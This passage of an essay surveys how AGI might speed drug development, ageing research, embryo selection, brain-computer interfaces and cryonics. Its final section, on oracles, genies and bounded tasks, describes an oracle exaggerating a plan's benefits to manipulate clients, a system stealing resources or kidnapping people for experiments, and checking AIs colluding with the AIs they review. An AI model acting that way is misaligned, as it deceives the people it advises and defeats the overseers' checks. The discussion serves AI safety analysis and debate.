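Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, an age-related disease that scars the lungs and often kills within a few years. Insilico Medicine, which makes the drug, used AI to choose its target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. The company's peer-reviewed paper, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, reports that going from target to candidate drug took about 18 months.

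*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed report of the drug's first trial in patients. The trial randomly assigned 71 patients in China to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. On average, patients who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air at the end than at the start, while the placebo group could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. This is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 people and the trial's main purpose was to check safety. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that the quality-of-life results were inconclusive.

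A phase III trial began in 2026. It aims to enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres and measure how fast they lose lung capacity over 52 weeks, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. In a statement from Insilico Medicine (2026), the lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the trial's start, if all goes well.

That would be in 2029 or 2030. Human trials began around the start of 2022, so the clinical stage would last about eight years, close to the industry median of 8.3. AI shortened the laboratory work but has so far made little difference to the rest of the drug's development.

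Biology takes up only part of that remaining time, though. Patients took the drug for 12 weeks in the first trial and will take it for 52 weeks in phase III, about a year and a quarter in total. Most of the other years go on recruiting patients, preparing the trials, analysing results and waiting for money or permission. An AGI and willing regulators could remove a good part of that delay, which supports Amodei's view in the case of a drug against one disease.

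As of October 2026, no AI-discovered drug has full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). Several have failed; one was Recursion Pharmaceuticals' REC-994, which showed too little benefit, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*.

### A timeline for one treatment

The table gives a rough schedule, in years, for a candidate pill to slow ageing as a whole, assuming it succeeds at the first attempt.

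| Step | Usual | With AGI | With AGI and a trusted marker of ageing | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a target and design the drug | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Mostly thinking |
| Test lifespan in mice, with safety tests alongside | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Mice growing old |
| Phase I | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Short tests and preparation |
| Phase II | 2 | 1 | 1 | Recruitment and months of treatment |
| Phase III | 7 | 6.5 | 1.5 | People growing old |
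| Analysis and approval | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Mostly paperwork |
| Total | 17 | 10.5 | 4.5 | |

The three years for design are based on Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF*, which puts the industry average at 2.5 to 4 years and the company's own average at 13 months. Mice live for two to three years. Starting with old mice, as the rapamycin test did, roughly halves the wait and suits a drug meant for people who are already old. The Phase III estimate is TAME's six years plus time to recruit. The other durations are round guesses, and an AGI might shorten them somewhat.

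The AGI saves 6.5 years in the second column, but six of the remaining 10.5 years are spent waiting for people to age. Thinking faster does not shorten that wait, as the speed-up formula predicts.

Choosing better candidates avoids false starts, although it doesn't shorten the schedule of a drug that works. A drug that fails at the end of phase III would have used up ten years. Better choices could save more time than anything in the table, but nobody can say how good an AGI's choices would be before it has seen results in people.

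Amodei's window ends ten years after powerful AI arrives. A drug for one disease could be developed well within that time, since it needs neither the mouse lifespan study nor the six-year trial. People might already be taking a pill that slows ageing by then, but conventional proof that it works would come slightly too late, even if the first candidate succeeded.

### Why a marker of ageing would save so much time

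A marker is an early sign of a later result. If a blood test could show within a year that a treatment was slowing ageing, researchers would not have to wait for illnesses and deaths. In the table, such a test saves six years, on top of the 6.5 that the AGI saves. Amodei guesses that reliable markers may be the most important thing still missing.

Many candidate markers of ageing already exist, including ageing clocks, which are formulas that estimate a person's age, or how long they are likely to live, from chemical marks on DNA or proteins in the blood. Some clocks predict death quite well in large populations. But changing a marker that predicts age doesn't necessarily slow ageing, just as dyeing grey hair doesn't extend life. A useful marker has to change if, and only if, a treatment slows ageing.

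Drug developers have made this mistake before. In 2006 Pfizer stopped a trial of torcetrapib in about 15,000 people. The drug raised "good" cholesterol by 72% and lowered "bad" cholesterol by about a quarter, which normally go with less heart disease, but more people died on the drug than without it.

Ageing clocks can also give different results for the same people. In an American trial of about 220 healthy adults, some participants cut their calories for two years. One DNA clock suggested that they were ageing 2–3% more slowly, while two others showed no clear change.

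The rentosertib trial provided a newer test. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico's AI-Driven IPF Candidate Rentosertib Shows Potential for Biological Age Reversal* (2026) announced that six protein clocks all showed a fall in biological age among treated patients. The study appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Nature Biotechnology*, with the company's chief executive as first author. The agreement between the clocks adds limited support because all six used blood from the same 42 patients over the same 12 weeks. These patients also had a serious lung disease, and a drug that treats it could change proteins in the blood without slowing ageing elsewhere in the body. Repeating the test in healthy older people would help separate the two explanations.

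To validate a marker of ageing, researchers have to run long trials showing that treatments which improve the marker early also reduce illness and death later. The marker can then shorten trials of later treatments, but it does little to speed up testing of the first. It may also give misleading results for a drug that acts on the body differently from those used to validate it.

Mouse studies offer one shortcut, since they could test many drugs and markers in parallel within about three years. An AGI could also analyse stored blood from old human trials, where researchers already know who later fell ill or died. But few of those trials tested anything likely to slow ageing, so there may be little for a marker to detect. A trial like TAME could supply better samples, but only if someone starts it years before the samples are needed.

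Amodei wants the markers of ageing to be "non-Goodhart-able", a reference to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. An AGI searching millions of drugs for the one that most lowers the reading on an ageing clock would be very good at finding drugs that lower the reading without slowing ageing.

### Making old cells behave like young ones

Nearly all of a person's cells carry the same DNA, but chemical marks on it help determine which genes each cell uses. These marks change with age. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's group found that four proteins could turn adult mouse cells into something like embryonic stem cells. Partial reprogramming uses some or all of these proteins for a limited time to try to restore youthful gene activity in an old cell without changing its type. If the process goes too far, the cell may lose its specialised function or become cancerous.

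In August 2025 OpenAI and Retro Biosciences, a company that works on ageing, announced that they had used a specialised language model to redesign two of the four proteins. In laboratory dishes, the new versions raised stem-cell markers more than 50-fold compared with the natural proteins, and the cells repaired DNA damage better. More than 30% of the model's designs for one protein raised those markers more than the original did, an unusually high proportion.

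This was a company announcement without peer review. It concerned a design problem in which candidates can be tested quickly, which suits AI well. The main measurement was how readily cells became stem cells. A treatment for people has to stop before cells reach that point, so stronger proteins could make it more effective or more dangerous, and only animal experiments can show which.

The first human trial of partial reprogramming uses the natural proteins. *First Human Cellular Reprogramming Trial Cleared by the FDA* reports that the FDA cleared it in January 2026, after experiments restored vision in rodents with injured optic nerves. Refractor's *Anti-aging gene therapy makes old cells young again in landmark human trial* reports a planned size of about 18 people. The treatment, ER-100, uses a harmless virus to carry the genes for three of Yamanaka's proteins into the eye. It omits the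 fourth, which is strongly linked to cancer. An antibiotic pill switches the genes on, so doctors can stop the process by stopping the pill.

Life Biosciences (2026), the company behind ER-100, published its first results on 8 October. Three people with glaucoma, which damages the nerve between eye and brain, had reached day 56 without serious side effects. In two of them, at least 28% of the points in a visual field test had improved by more than 4 decibels, so the patients could detect a light about two and a half times dimmer there.

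The headline of Park (2026), *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*, goes somewhat beyond the evidence, even with the word "may". The company's results cover safety and vision but not whether the cells became younger. There was no placebo group, and results on this kind of vision test vary between visits and often improve with practice. A larger trial with a comparison group could show within a year or so whether ER-100 improves sight, and this speed is an advantage of trying to reverse ageing in one organ.

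Treating the whole body would be much harder. An approved gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease of infants uses about 10^14 virus particles per kilogram to reach cells throughout the body. The same dose per kilogram in a 70-kilogram adult would be around 35,000 times the first ER-100 dose, and high doses of such viruses have killed patients in several trials. Manufacturing would also be a bottleneck. At a good yield of 10^14 particles per litre of cell culture, each adult would need about 70 litres, and treating 100 million people would take 7 billion litres. A pill would be far easier to supply. Giving a billion people 60 milligrams a day would take about 22,000 tonnes a year, roughly half the world's output of aspirin.

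### Reforming trials

Some of the delay is institutional, and governments could reduce it without new science. Drug regulators normally approve treatments for particular diseases, which gives companies little reason to run a trial of ageing as a whole. An agreed rule, such as approval for any drug that delays several major diseases at once, would give them a clear target. One of TAME's aims is to establish such a rule.

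A trial can also test several drugs against one comparison group, so testing ten drugs takes one such group instead of ten. Britain's RECOVERY trial used this approach for COVID. It began in March 2020, and by June it had shown that a cheap steroid reduced deaths among the sickest patients. Simple paperwork and a network of hospitals ready to take part made this speed possible, but it also depended on patients recovering or dying within weeks.

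For ageing, the most powerful reform would be provisional approval, which lets people take a treatment based on its effect on a biological marker while a longer trial continues. People would get the treatment years earlier, but they wouldn't learn any sooner whether it works. The FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab this way in 2021 because it cleared a protein suspected of causing the disease from the brain. Its maker discontinued it in 2024 without finishing the trial meant to confirm a benefit. A trial of a provisionally approved ageing drug would also have to keep thousands of people on a placebo for six years while the drug was on sale.

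## Raising intelligence, linking brains to computers, and reviving the cryopreserved

Genetic changes to embryos, like treatments for ageing, take a long time to prove effective, because a child takes about two decades to become an adult. Brain-computer interfaces can show results within weeks of an operation, but their hardware has to survive inside living tissue. Cryopreservation leaves most of the hard work to later generations, but the preservation itself has to be done well today.

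### Choosing among embryos

In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory and transfer an embryo to the womb. For embryo selection, the laboratory also reads the DNA of a few cells from each embryo and calculates a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants. Parents can then choose the embryo with the highest score. Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus already sell this kind of selection, according to Live Science (2026).

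The expected gain in IQ over an embryo picked at random is

gain = 15 × √(V/2) × m

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, a measure of how widely it varies. V is the share of that variation that the score can predict from the child's own genes. The formula halves V because embryos of the same parents have half the genetic variance of unrelated people. m is how many standard deviations the best of several random draws from a bell curve lies above the average. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand.

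| Embryos | V = 5% | V = 14% | V = 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| 100 | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 13 | 20 |

The 5% column is close to what older public scores achieve. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a geneticist's critique, uses 14%, from a large sibling study, as the upper limit for any score of this type. Gwern's *Embryo selection* used 33%, based on studies of unrelated people. Estimates from unrelated people can include the effects of family circumstances as well as those of the child's genes, so the sibling figure is safer.

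Advocates don't claim much more than critics do. *How to Make Superbabies*, an enthusiastic essay by the founders of a gene-editing company, also puts the gain at about 6 points from ten embryos, and only about 12 from 500. Even ten healthy embryos is optimistic for one couple. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* reports that Herasight hopes to make eggs from other cells, which would supply many more embryos. The table shows why even that would help only moderately.

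### What limits prediction

According to King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict*, polygenic scores can now account for up to 18% of the differences between people in cognitive and educational outcomes. But about half of the predictive power comes from differences between families, according to a summary of *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities*, so parents can't use that half when choosing among their own embryos.

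One company that sells embryo selection reports a better result. In 4,642 pairs of siblings, its score predicted differences within families nearly as well as differences between unrelated people. By the formula, this would give about 6 points from ten embryos, or 7 after allowing for errors in the short intelligence test. The company has not published how it built the score, so nobody else can reproduce it. The score also works less well outside the European populations that supplied its data. In African Americans, its effect is about two thirds as large.

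Raising intelligence through gene editing is held back mostly by a lack of data. *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible*, a 2023 essay from the same circle as *Superbabies*, says researchers had intelligence scores for only about 130,000 people with known DNA, against 3 million for years of schooling. It blames a taboo on studying the genetics of intelligence. Testing a few million volunteers whose DNA a company has already read might take a year or two, so the delay comes more from institutions than from the time the tests would take. An AGI could analyse the data better but would still need someone to collect it.

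### Editing embryos

Selection can only use variants that the two parents have. Editing can add others, and *How to Make Superbabies* estimates that 500 edits would raise IQ by about 50 points. Achieving that would require much more knowledge than selection does. Neighbouring variants are usually inherited together, so a genetic score can predict IQ well even if it includes a variant that has no effect but sits beside one that does, whereas editing the variant with no effect would not change IQ.

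The estimate also assumes that the effects add up. That works fairly well within the normal human range, but in the 2023 essay's model, changing every variant could produce an IQ of about 900, a figure its author doesn't believe either.

Current techniques are far from 500 edits. *How to Make Superbabies* puts the limit at perhaps five in the day or so before a fertilised egg first divides. In June 2026, two teams reported more precise editing of human embryos, using a tool that swaps one letter of DNA without cutting both strands. Johnson reports in *DNA editing of human embryos reignites debate over designer babies* that the tool avoided the serious chromosome damage of earlier methods. It still changed some neighbouring letters by mistake, and many embryos ended up with a mixture of edited and unedited cells. The researchers say they are not ready to discuss clinical use.

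The risk of harm also grows with the number of edits. If each edit has a 0.1% chance of doing serious harm, five edits carry a risk of about 0.5% and 500 edits a risk of about 39%. The essay's solution is to edit stem cells in a dish a few genes at a time, discard the failures, and turn a finished cell into an embryo. Stem cells normally lose the ability to form a whole organism once they grow in a dish. A 2023 discovery may overcome this, but according to the essay it is unproven in primates.

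*Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025) predicted that editing many genes in embryos to prevent disease could become feasible within three decades. A reply in the same issue of *Nature*, *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025), argued that the risks are considerable and the benefits uncertain. An AGI might shorten that timeline, since much of the work is designing editors and testing them on cells that divide daily.

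### Why the result takes two decades

AI can't make a child grow up faster, and a toddler's test results can't show whether selection worked. In *Charting the Cognitive Development of Children Using Adult "Polygenic g Scores"*, Lin and Plomin followed the same people from age 2 to 25. The correlation between their polygenic scores and their measured IQ rose from 0.03 at age 2 to 0.37 at age 25, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

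A trial of embryo selection would need about 100 children in each group to reliably detect a 6-point IQ difference, far fewer than a trial of an ageing drug would need. But if parents chose the embryos in 2027, the children would not turn 20 until 2048.

For selection, this delays the benefits more than it delays finding out whether the scores work. Millions of adult siblings already differ by chance in the variants they inherited, so researchers can check a score on them today. Nobody has grown up with 500 deliberate edits, so the first generation of heavily edited people would also be the first human test. Testing on monkeys first would reveal some dangers, but macaques take four or five years to mature, and researchers couldn't use them to measure the effect on IQ.

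Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the following 50 years. That still looks about right. Making people much cleverer soon after AGI arrives would require enhancing adults.

### Editing adult brains

The 2023 essay proposes raising intelligence by editing genes in the roughly 200 billion cells of a living brain. Tiny bubbles of fat, like those in some COVID vaccines, would carry the instructions for a gene editor after being injected into the blood. If the treatment worked, it could show an effect within months.

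The essay lists its assumptions, and they reduce the expected gain steeply. Half the edits succeed in an average cell. An edit has half the effect in an adult that it would have in an embryo, because some of the genes matter mainly while the brain is forming. The tools can reach 90% of the variants, 98% of those are safe to change, and stray errors cancel 5% of the benefit. Multiplying these gives

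0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 0.21

With the data available in 2023, perfect edits to an embryo would have added about 30 IQ points, which implies a gain of about 6 for an adult. According to the essay, data from millions of people would allow far larger gains, possibly over 100 points.

The second 0.5 is a guess. One gene that guides young neurons is about 80 times less active at age 27 than before birth, so editing it in an adult would probably do little. If adult edits had a twentieth of their embryonic effect, the 6 points would shrink to less than one.

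Delivery is the first obstacle, though. Most fat bubbles end up in the liver, and the walls of the brain's blood vessels block most of the rest. A commenter on *Significantly enhancing adult intelligence with gene editing* estimates that delivery to a whole organ has to become 100 to 1,000 times more efficient. The editing also has to improve. The essay cites a record of 31 different edits in one cell, set in a laboratory cell type that is unusually easy to edit. Hundreds of edits would take repeated doses, and the immune system may attack the later doses.

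An AGI could design thousands of new coatings for the bubbles, but it would have to test them in animals, and the results may not apply to humans. One well-known virus enters the brain very efficiently in some strains of mice but poorly in monkeys, because it uses a protein that primates lack. The obstacle is therefore scientific, but each test takes weeks instead of decades. An AGI could save far more time on this genetic route than on the other, but the eventual benefit is much less certain.

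### Brain-computer interfaces in human trials

In a brain-computer interface, software called a decoder translates the electrical signals of neurons into words or movements. To train a speech decoder, the patient tries to say sentences shown on a screen. The decoder learns which signals go with which sounds, and a language model chooses the most likely words.

The aim so far is to restore communication to paralysed people. The best speech results come from trials with one person each:

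| Trial | Electrodes | Words per minute | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2023 | 128, in the brain | 62 | 24% |
| University of California, San Francisco, 2023 | 253, on its surface | 78 | 25% |
| University of California, Davis, 2024 | 256, in the brain | 32 | 2.5% |
| Davis, same patient, 2025 | The same 256 | 56 | About 1% |

The San Francisco trial used a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, and the others used 125,000. The speed in the last row comes from nearly two years of daily use, and the error rate comes from formal tests. In daily use, the man rated about 92% of his sentences as at least mostly correct. People normally converse at about 150 words per minute.

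Larger trials have tested simpler tasks. Neuralink said in January 2026 that its trials had 21 participants, most of whom control a cursor. Synchron threads its device through a vein, which avoids opening the skull, but the device's 16 electrodes can provide only simple commands. Synchron reported no device-related deaths or lasting disability in six Americans after a year.

### Better decoding, slower hardware

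AI has clearly improved decoding. The Davis patient's speed rose from 32 to 56 words per minute without new electrodes, though practice probably helped too. A competition provided cleaner evidence, because all the teams decoded the same Stanford recordings and any gain had to come from software. The winners reduced the share of wrong words from about 10% to under 6%.

Most of the 64 electrode threads in Neuralink's first patient reportedly pulled out of his brain within weeks. Engineers changed the software, and he went on to control a cursor faster than before, but software can't recover information that no electrode picks up.

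Hardware has improved more slowly. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in 2011 that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that pace, increasing Neuralink's 1,024 electrodes to a million would take ten doublings, or about 70 years. More money and better designs could speed this up, and optical methods already reach far more cells in animals. In people, though, every electrode needs a safe path into the brain. The brain also moves inside the skull, and scar tissue forms around many implants and weakens their signals.

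An AGI could design thinner electrode threads for brain implants and better surgical robots. Engineers can test how materials age in hot salt water, but they can learn how living tissue reacts to an implant only by leaving it in place over time. A company that promises an implant will last ten years needs a trial nearly that long, or a reliable early sign that an implant will fail.

None of this would yet make a healthy person more capable. The fastest result in the table is about the speed of a good typist. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology estimate that people think and act at about 10 bits per second, whether they are typing, speaking or solving puzzles. If so, the speed of a faster output channel would soon be limited by how quickly its user could decide what to say.

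Enhancement would require reading or writing thoughts themselves, and nobody knows how the brain encodes them. Researchers can learn the signals for speech because they know which sentence the patient is attempting, but they have no such reference for a half-formed idea. Methods for writing into the brain are even cruder. In 2021 a Spanish team put 96 electrodes into a blind woman's visual cortex, and she learned to recognise some letters from flashes of light. To insert knowledge of chemistry, an AGI would first need many recordings from people who are learning chemistry, and the shortage of electrodes would limit those recordings too.

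### The cryonics bet

Cryonics organisations cryopreserve people in the hope that a later civilisation can revive them. Asterisk's *Brain Freeze*, by Aurelia Song of the preservation company Nectome, describes how the American teacher Robert Ettinger made the original case for cryonics in the 1960s. Scientists could already freeze and revive single cells, and he thought doing the same for whole people was largely a matter of scale. He expected freezing to become standard care within about five years.

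Reviving whole people turned out to be much harder, and supporters now rely on future technology to fix the damage. They hope either to repair the body with molecular machines or to scan the brain and emulate it. *Mechanosynthesis* describes Freitas's proposal to start the molecular repairs while the patient is still frozen, so that warming doesn't cause further harm.

A cryopreserved person can be revived only if several things all happen. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 30% chance that the preserved brain still contains the person's memories and character, a 50% chance that it stays cold for long enough, a 50% chance that the technology to revive the person is developed, and a 50% chance that someone then uses it. The overall chance is a little under 4%. If AGI made the technology certain, the overall chance would double to 7.5%.

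If AGI arrives early, it could also help by shortening the time people must stay in storage. A storage organisation with a 1% chance of failing each year has a 60% chance of lasting 50 years but only a 13% chance of lasting 200. Of the people frozen in the 1960s, James Bedford appears to be the only one still in storage.

But no later technology can improve the first number for someone already preserved, so good preservation can't wait for AGI, even though revival can. A repairer can restore a torn page if the pieces still show what it said. If many different pages would have left the same ashes, nobody can tell which one burned, however intelligent they are.

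### How much structure survives

The two main methods damage the brain in different ways. Vitrification replaces much of the brain's water with antifreeze so it cools into a glass without forming ice. Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation first pumps in a chemical that locks proteins in place, then adds antifreeze and cools the brain. The chemical kills by any current medical standard and would make biological revival much harder, so this method mostly suits people who expect emulation.

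The evidence for the aldehyde method is stronger, at least under ideal conditions. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images* describes electron microscopy of a pig brain entered for a prize that required an intact connectome. The entry won in 2018, but the judges examined only samples of the brain, because nobody could trace a whole pig connectome then, and nobody can now.

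That brain came from a planned laboratory procedure, but most people die at unplanned times. Nectome has since adapted the method for use after physician-assisted death. Future Timeline (2026) reports that the adapted method preserved neurons and synapses in pigs in fine detail, though the result comes from a preprint that has not yet passed peer review. According to *Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation* (2026), the team found that the procedure has to start within about 14 minutes of the heart stopping, because after that clots block the vessels that carry the chemicals. Few deaths outside a planned setting would meet that limit.

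When blood vessels no longer work, technicians can soak a chemically fixed brain in antifreeze instead of pumping it through them. *Aldehyde-based cryopreservation of whole brains* found that the antifreeze takes about ten months to spread through a human brain. Freezing too early seemed to leave ice damage.

Vitrification instead dehydrates the brain, which can lose half its weight because the antifreeze draws water out faster than it can enter the cells. *Honey, I shrunk the brain* reviews a 2026 preprint by Greg Fahy and colleagues at the company 21st Century Medicine. In shrunken rabbit brains, the team could see synapses but could not clearly follow individual nerve fibres. Partly reversing the shrinkage gave better images, but reversing it further made some neurons burst. The team says it has solved this in work it has not yet published.

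The preprint also covers one man, who died of cancer at 73. His brain had two days of poor oxygen supply before death and three hours without circulation afterwards, which is closer to what many cryonics patients go through. Samples stored for four years had no obvious ice damage, and cells regained their general shape when the team partly rehydrated them. But the team checked the rehydrated samples only with a light microscope, which can't show whether the connections are traceable. The reviewer favours the aldehyde method, but a better microscope image could address his main complaint.

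AGI could improve these methods fairly quickly, because a rabbit experiment takes days and the result is visible under a microscope soon afterwards. Having a team present at the moment of death is more of an institutional problem, since it depends on assisted-dying laws and hospitals' cooperation.

### What would refute the bet

Supporters of cryopreservation can always reply that future technology might repair the damage, so the question to test is whether the information in the brain survives. There is some reason to think memories are stored in lasting structure, since surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients wake with their memories. This shows that memory doesn't need continuous activity, but it doesn't show that memories could be found with a microscope.

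Carboncopies Foundation's *Carboncopies Connect* (2025) describes a $100,000 prize for the first team to read a non-trivial memory from a static map of synapses alone. A success would support the idea behind cryonics. If nobody wins for a decade, that would be weak evidence against it, because the maps or the decoding may not be good enough yet.

In a stronger test, researchers would train animals on different tasks and preserve their brains, and other researchers who didn't know which animal had learned what would try to work it out from the tissue. Suppose they succeeded with brains preserved immediately but did no better than chance with brains preserved after the delays typical of human cases. If better imaging didn't help, and the missing details differed unpredictably between animals, that would be strong evidence that people preserved after similar delays have permanently lost such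 memories. If identifying the task required measuring a molecule that the preservation process washes out, the method would fail even when started promptly.

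## Setting the task and checking the result

After choosing a goal with a clear deliverable, an AGI's owners would still have to decide what kind of request to make. They could ask the system questions, assign it one bounded project, divide the work among many specialised AI systems, or give a single system a general aim and let it choose the means. Writers on AI still use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's names for three of these arrangements. An oracle answers questions, a genie carries out orders, and a sovereign pursues long-term goals on its own.

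### What each form of request demands

AI Prospects' *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* defines an oracle as a "non-agentic question-answering AI", meaning it has no aims of its own to pursue in the world. A company could ask an oracle for a molecule that blocks a certain protein, and people would then make and test the molecule. The oracle's answers affect what people do in the laboratory, even though it does no work there itself, so it matters how its developers train it.

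Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, explains why. Suppose a plan would bring a benefit of 10 if the client followed it, and after an honest description the client is 30% likely to do so. If the developers score the oracle on actual results, the plan earns an average score of 3. The oracle could raise that to 9 by exaggerating the benefits until the client is 90% likely to agree. If the developers instead assume the client follows the plan and score the predicted result, exaggeration doesn't raise the score, which is 10 either way. Drexler also proposes that the oracle offer several options with different costs and risks. His scoring rule is sound in principle but hard to apply, because nobody sees the results of advice that clients reject. He also concedes that competition may favour products whose advice is appealing over those whose advice is good.

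A task-directed AGI corresponds to Bostrom's genie. *Task-directed AGI*, an article on Arbital, a website about making AI do what people intend, lists its advantages. The system can stop and ask its users what they mean. It needs only enough power for the task, and its makers don't have to describe everything that people value. Explaining "cure cancer" well enough that no patient dies of the cure is still hard, but probably easier than explaining all of human ethics. The article describes the gain as a step from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". It also warns that the owners of a genie will be tempted to misuse it for as long as they can give it orders.

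A commenter on the article objects that a system which waits for a human at every medium-term decision would fall far behind its competitors. He prefers one that asks occasionally and otherwise predicts what the human would have said. For most transhumanist goals, human review would add little delay because experiments are slow anyway. In a programme of four consecutive six-month experiments, a week of review before each one adds about 4% to the total time. In mathematics or software, where the work takes hours, the same reviews would take up most of the schedule.

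Drexler proposes using many AI services, each of which does a limited job. In drug research, for example, some systems would model cells, others would propose molecules or plan experiments, and others would compare the proposals. People would decide on funding, animal experiments and the treatment of patients. Nate Soares had warned that a superintelligence told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replies that nobody needs to give all of medical research to one system as a single task.

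A sovereign might aim to reduce ageing as far as possible. It would never finish, because there would always be a little more ageing to remove, and it would have to know what else people value to weigh those things against longer life. A goal with a clear deliverable doesn't need a sovereign. Yudkowsky still advises researchers to think about sovereigns first, because this produces a fuller list of problems to check a genie for.

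### What makes a task bounded

Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* uses the example of Disney's sorcerer's apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron and it keeps fetching water until the workshop floods. Even filling one cauldron is an open-ended job if the goal is to be as certain as possible that it's full, because another bucket always helps a little, perhaps by raising the probability from 99.9% to 99.99%. If the order is instead to make it 95% likely that the cauldron is full, with as little effort as possible, the broomstick has no reason to continue once it reaches 95%.

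The limit has to apply to the system's subprocesses too. Arbital points out that a single subprocess that tries to improve memory efficiency "as far as possible" would make part of the system open-ended, even if the overall project were limited.

A bounded request for a milligram of diamond-like parts would state the quantity, the acceptable error rate and how sure the operators need to be. It would also limit time, energy, money and equipment. Without these limits, a system could reasonably build a thousand extra machines to be slightly more certain of producing the milligram.

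Side effects are harder to limit than effort. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of a system that can paint all cars pink without turning everything within its reach into pink cars. Arbital's *Limited AGI* describes one proposal, which is to penalise plans for their impact on the world so that the system has no incentive to carry out large ones. Nobody has found a definition of impact that works reliably. A system that tried to reduce its impact without limit might take extreme measures to erase every trace of its work, which would itself be a large effect.

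### The strawberry problem

Yudkowsky combined these difficulties in a test. The AI has to put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular but not the molecular level, on a plate and then do nothing else.

Making two strawberries that match cell for cell requires great ability. Growers can already produce plants with the same DNA, but their fruits still differ in the number and arrangement of cells. Matching the cells would mean controlling how each one divides or building the fruit cell by cell, which Yudkowsky considers comparable to nanotechnology. Letting the molecules differ keeps the task conceivable, since molecules in wet tissue never stop moving.

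The remaining requirements concern control. The operators first have to convey what they want. Yudkowsky's *Goal-concept identification* treats asking for "a strawberry, and not a fake plastic strawberry" as a separate problem from side effects. The system then has to do the task without harming anything, and stop when it is done. The instruction to do "nothing else" can't be taken literally, because the system must use electricity and take atoms from somewhere. A workable version would put all the materials in one building and forbid the system from steering anything outside it.

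An AI with good intentions could still fail the test. If it cared about people in general, it might finish the strawberries and then start curing diseases, because that would help people more. The operators would have to make it respect a limit even when crossing it would do good.

Critics say that a goal as odd as copying a strawberry may be harder to instil than a useful one, so failing at it would prove little. Others suspect that a thousand plant scientists could succeed after a century of work, without nanotechnology. Both points are reasonable, but a realistic request, such as to build a self-copying machine, make one milligram of parts and then stop, requires the same kind of ability and the same kind of limit. Failing to stop would be far more serious with a machine that can copy itself than with a strawberry.

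### Whether such a system is already too dangerous

In a list of dangers that he wrote in 2022 and that MIRI publishes, Yudkowsky argues that a system able to do such a task could also kill everyone, and that safety would depend entirely on its not doing so. He compares it to a nuclear core that stays safe only while people actively maintain the right conditions. His case has several parts:

- Abilities carry over from one use to another. Nobody can build a system that is able to drive red cars but not blue ones, and skill at designing nanosystems would be useful for much else.
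- A developer can't train a system on a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology, because they would cost too much. The ability has to extend far beyond the training, so the good behaviour must extend just as far.
- People can't judge the result by reading the design. An engineer in the thirteenth century who saw the plans of an air conditioner would not understand why the air comes out cold.
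- A large enough mistake leaves nobody to try again.

Drexler accepts that a single general agent with such a task would be risky, and proposes dividing the design work. One component would turn a conversation with the client into a technical specification. Others would generate candidate designs, simulate them, score them and look for faults. None would have the job of improving itself or changing the world. Any that did extra work would waste computing power, so developers would tend to replace it. People would make the main decisions. Drexler sees no loss in that: "If AI systems can make excellent decisions, then they can suggest excellent options."

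Yudkowsky answers that sufficiently intelligent systems could coordinate with one another, so an AI that checks a design might side with the AI that produced it. Drexler thinks such collusion depends on conditions that operators could easily disrupt. Nobody has been able to test either claim on systems as capable as the ones they have in mind.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of task. Yudkowsky is thinking of a task powerful enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI, and he says no such task is safe. Developing a pill for lung scarring is a much less demanding task. Chemists can make the molecule in a flask, test it on cells and throw it away if it fails. For goals like this, Drexler's division of labour looks like a good answer.

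Dividing the work among separate AIs gives less protection when the product is a nanofactory. It limits what each AI does, but the parts still end up in one machine, and nobody could follow how 100 million atoms would interact, so the finished product could still be dangerous. A careful client would add a safeguard to the machine, such as making it depend on an ingredient that exists only in the laboratory, so that it could not copy itself elsewhere.

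Arbital describes another kind of limit, a genie that knows a great deal about matter but is allowed to model human minds only slightly or not at all. This would suit designing a nanofactory, which involves no psychology, but not brain emulation, where the task is to model a mind.

### A procedure for checking

If people can't verify a design by reading it, they have to rely on tests, and they can arrange the project so that the tests come early and are hard to pass by accident:

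1. Before the work starts, write down the deliverable, the equipment and money the AI may use, and the results that would end the project.
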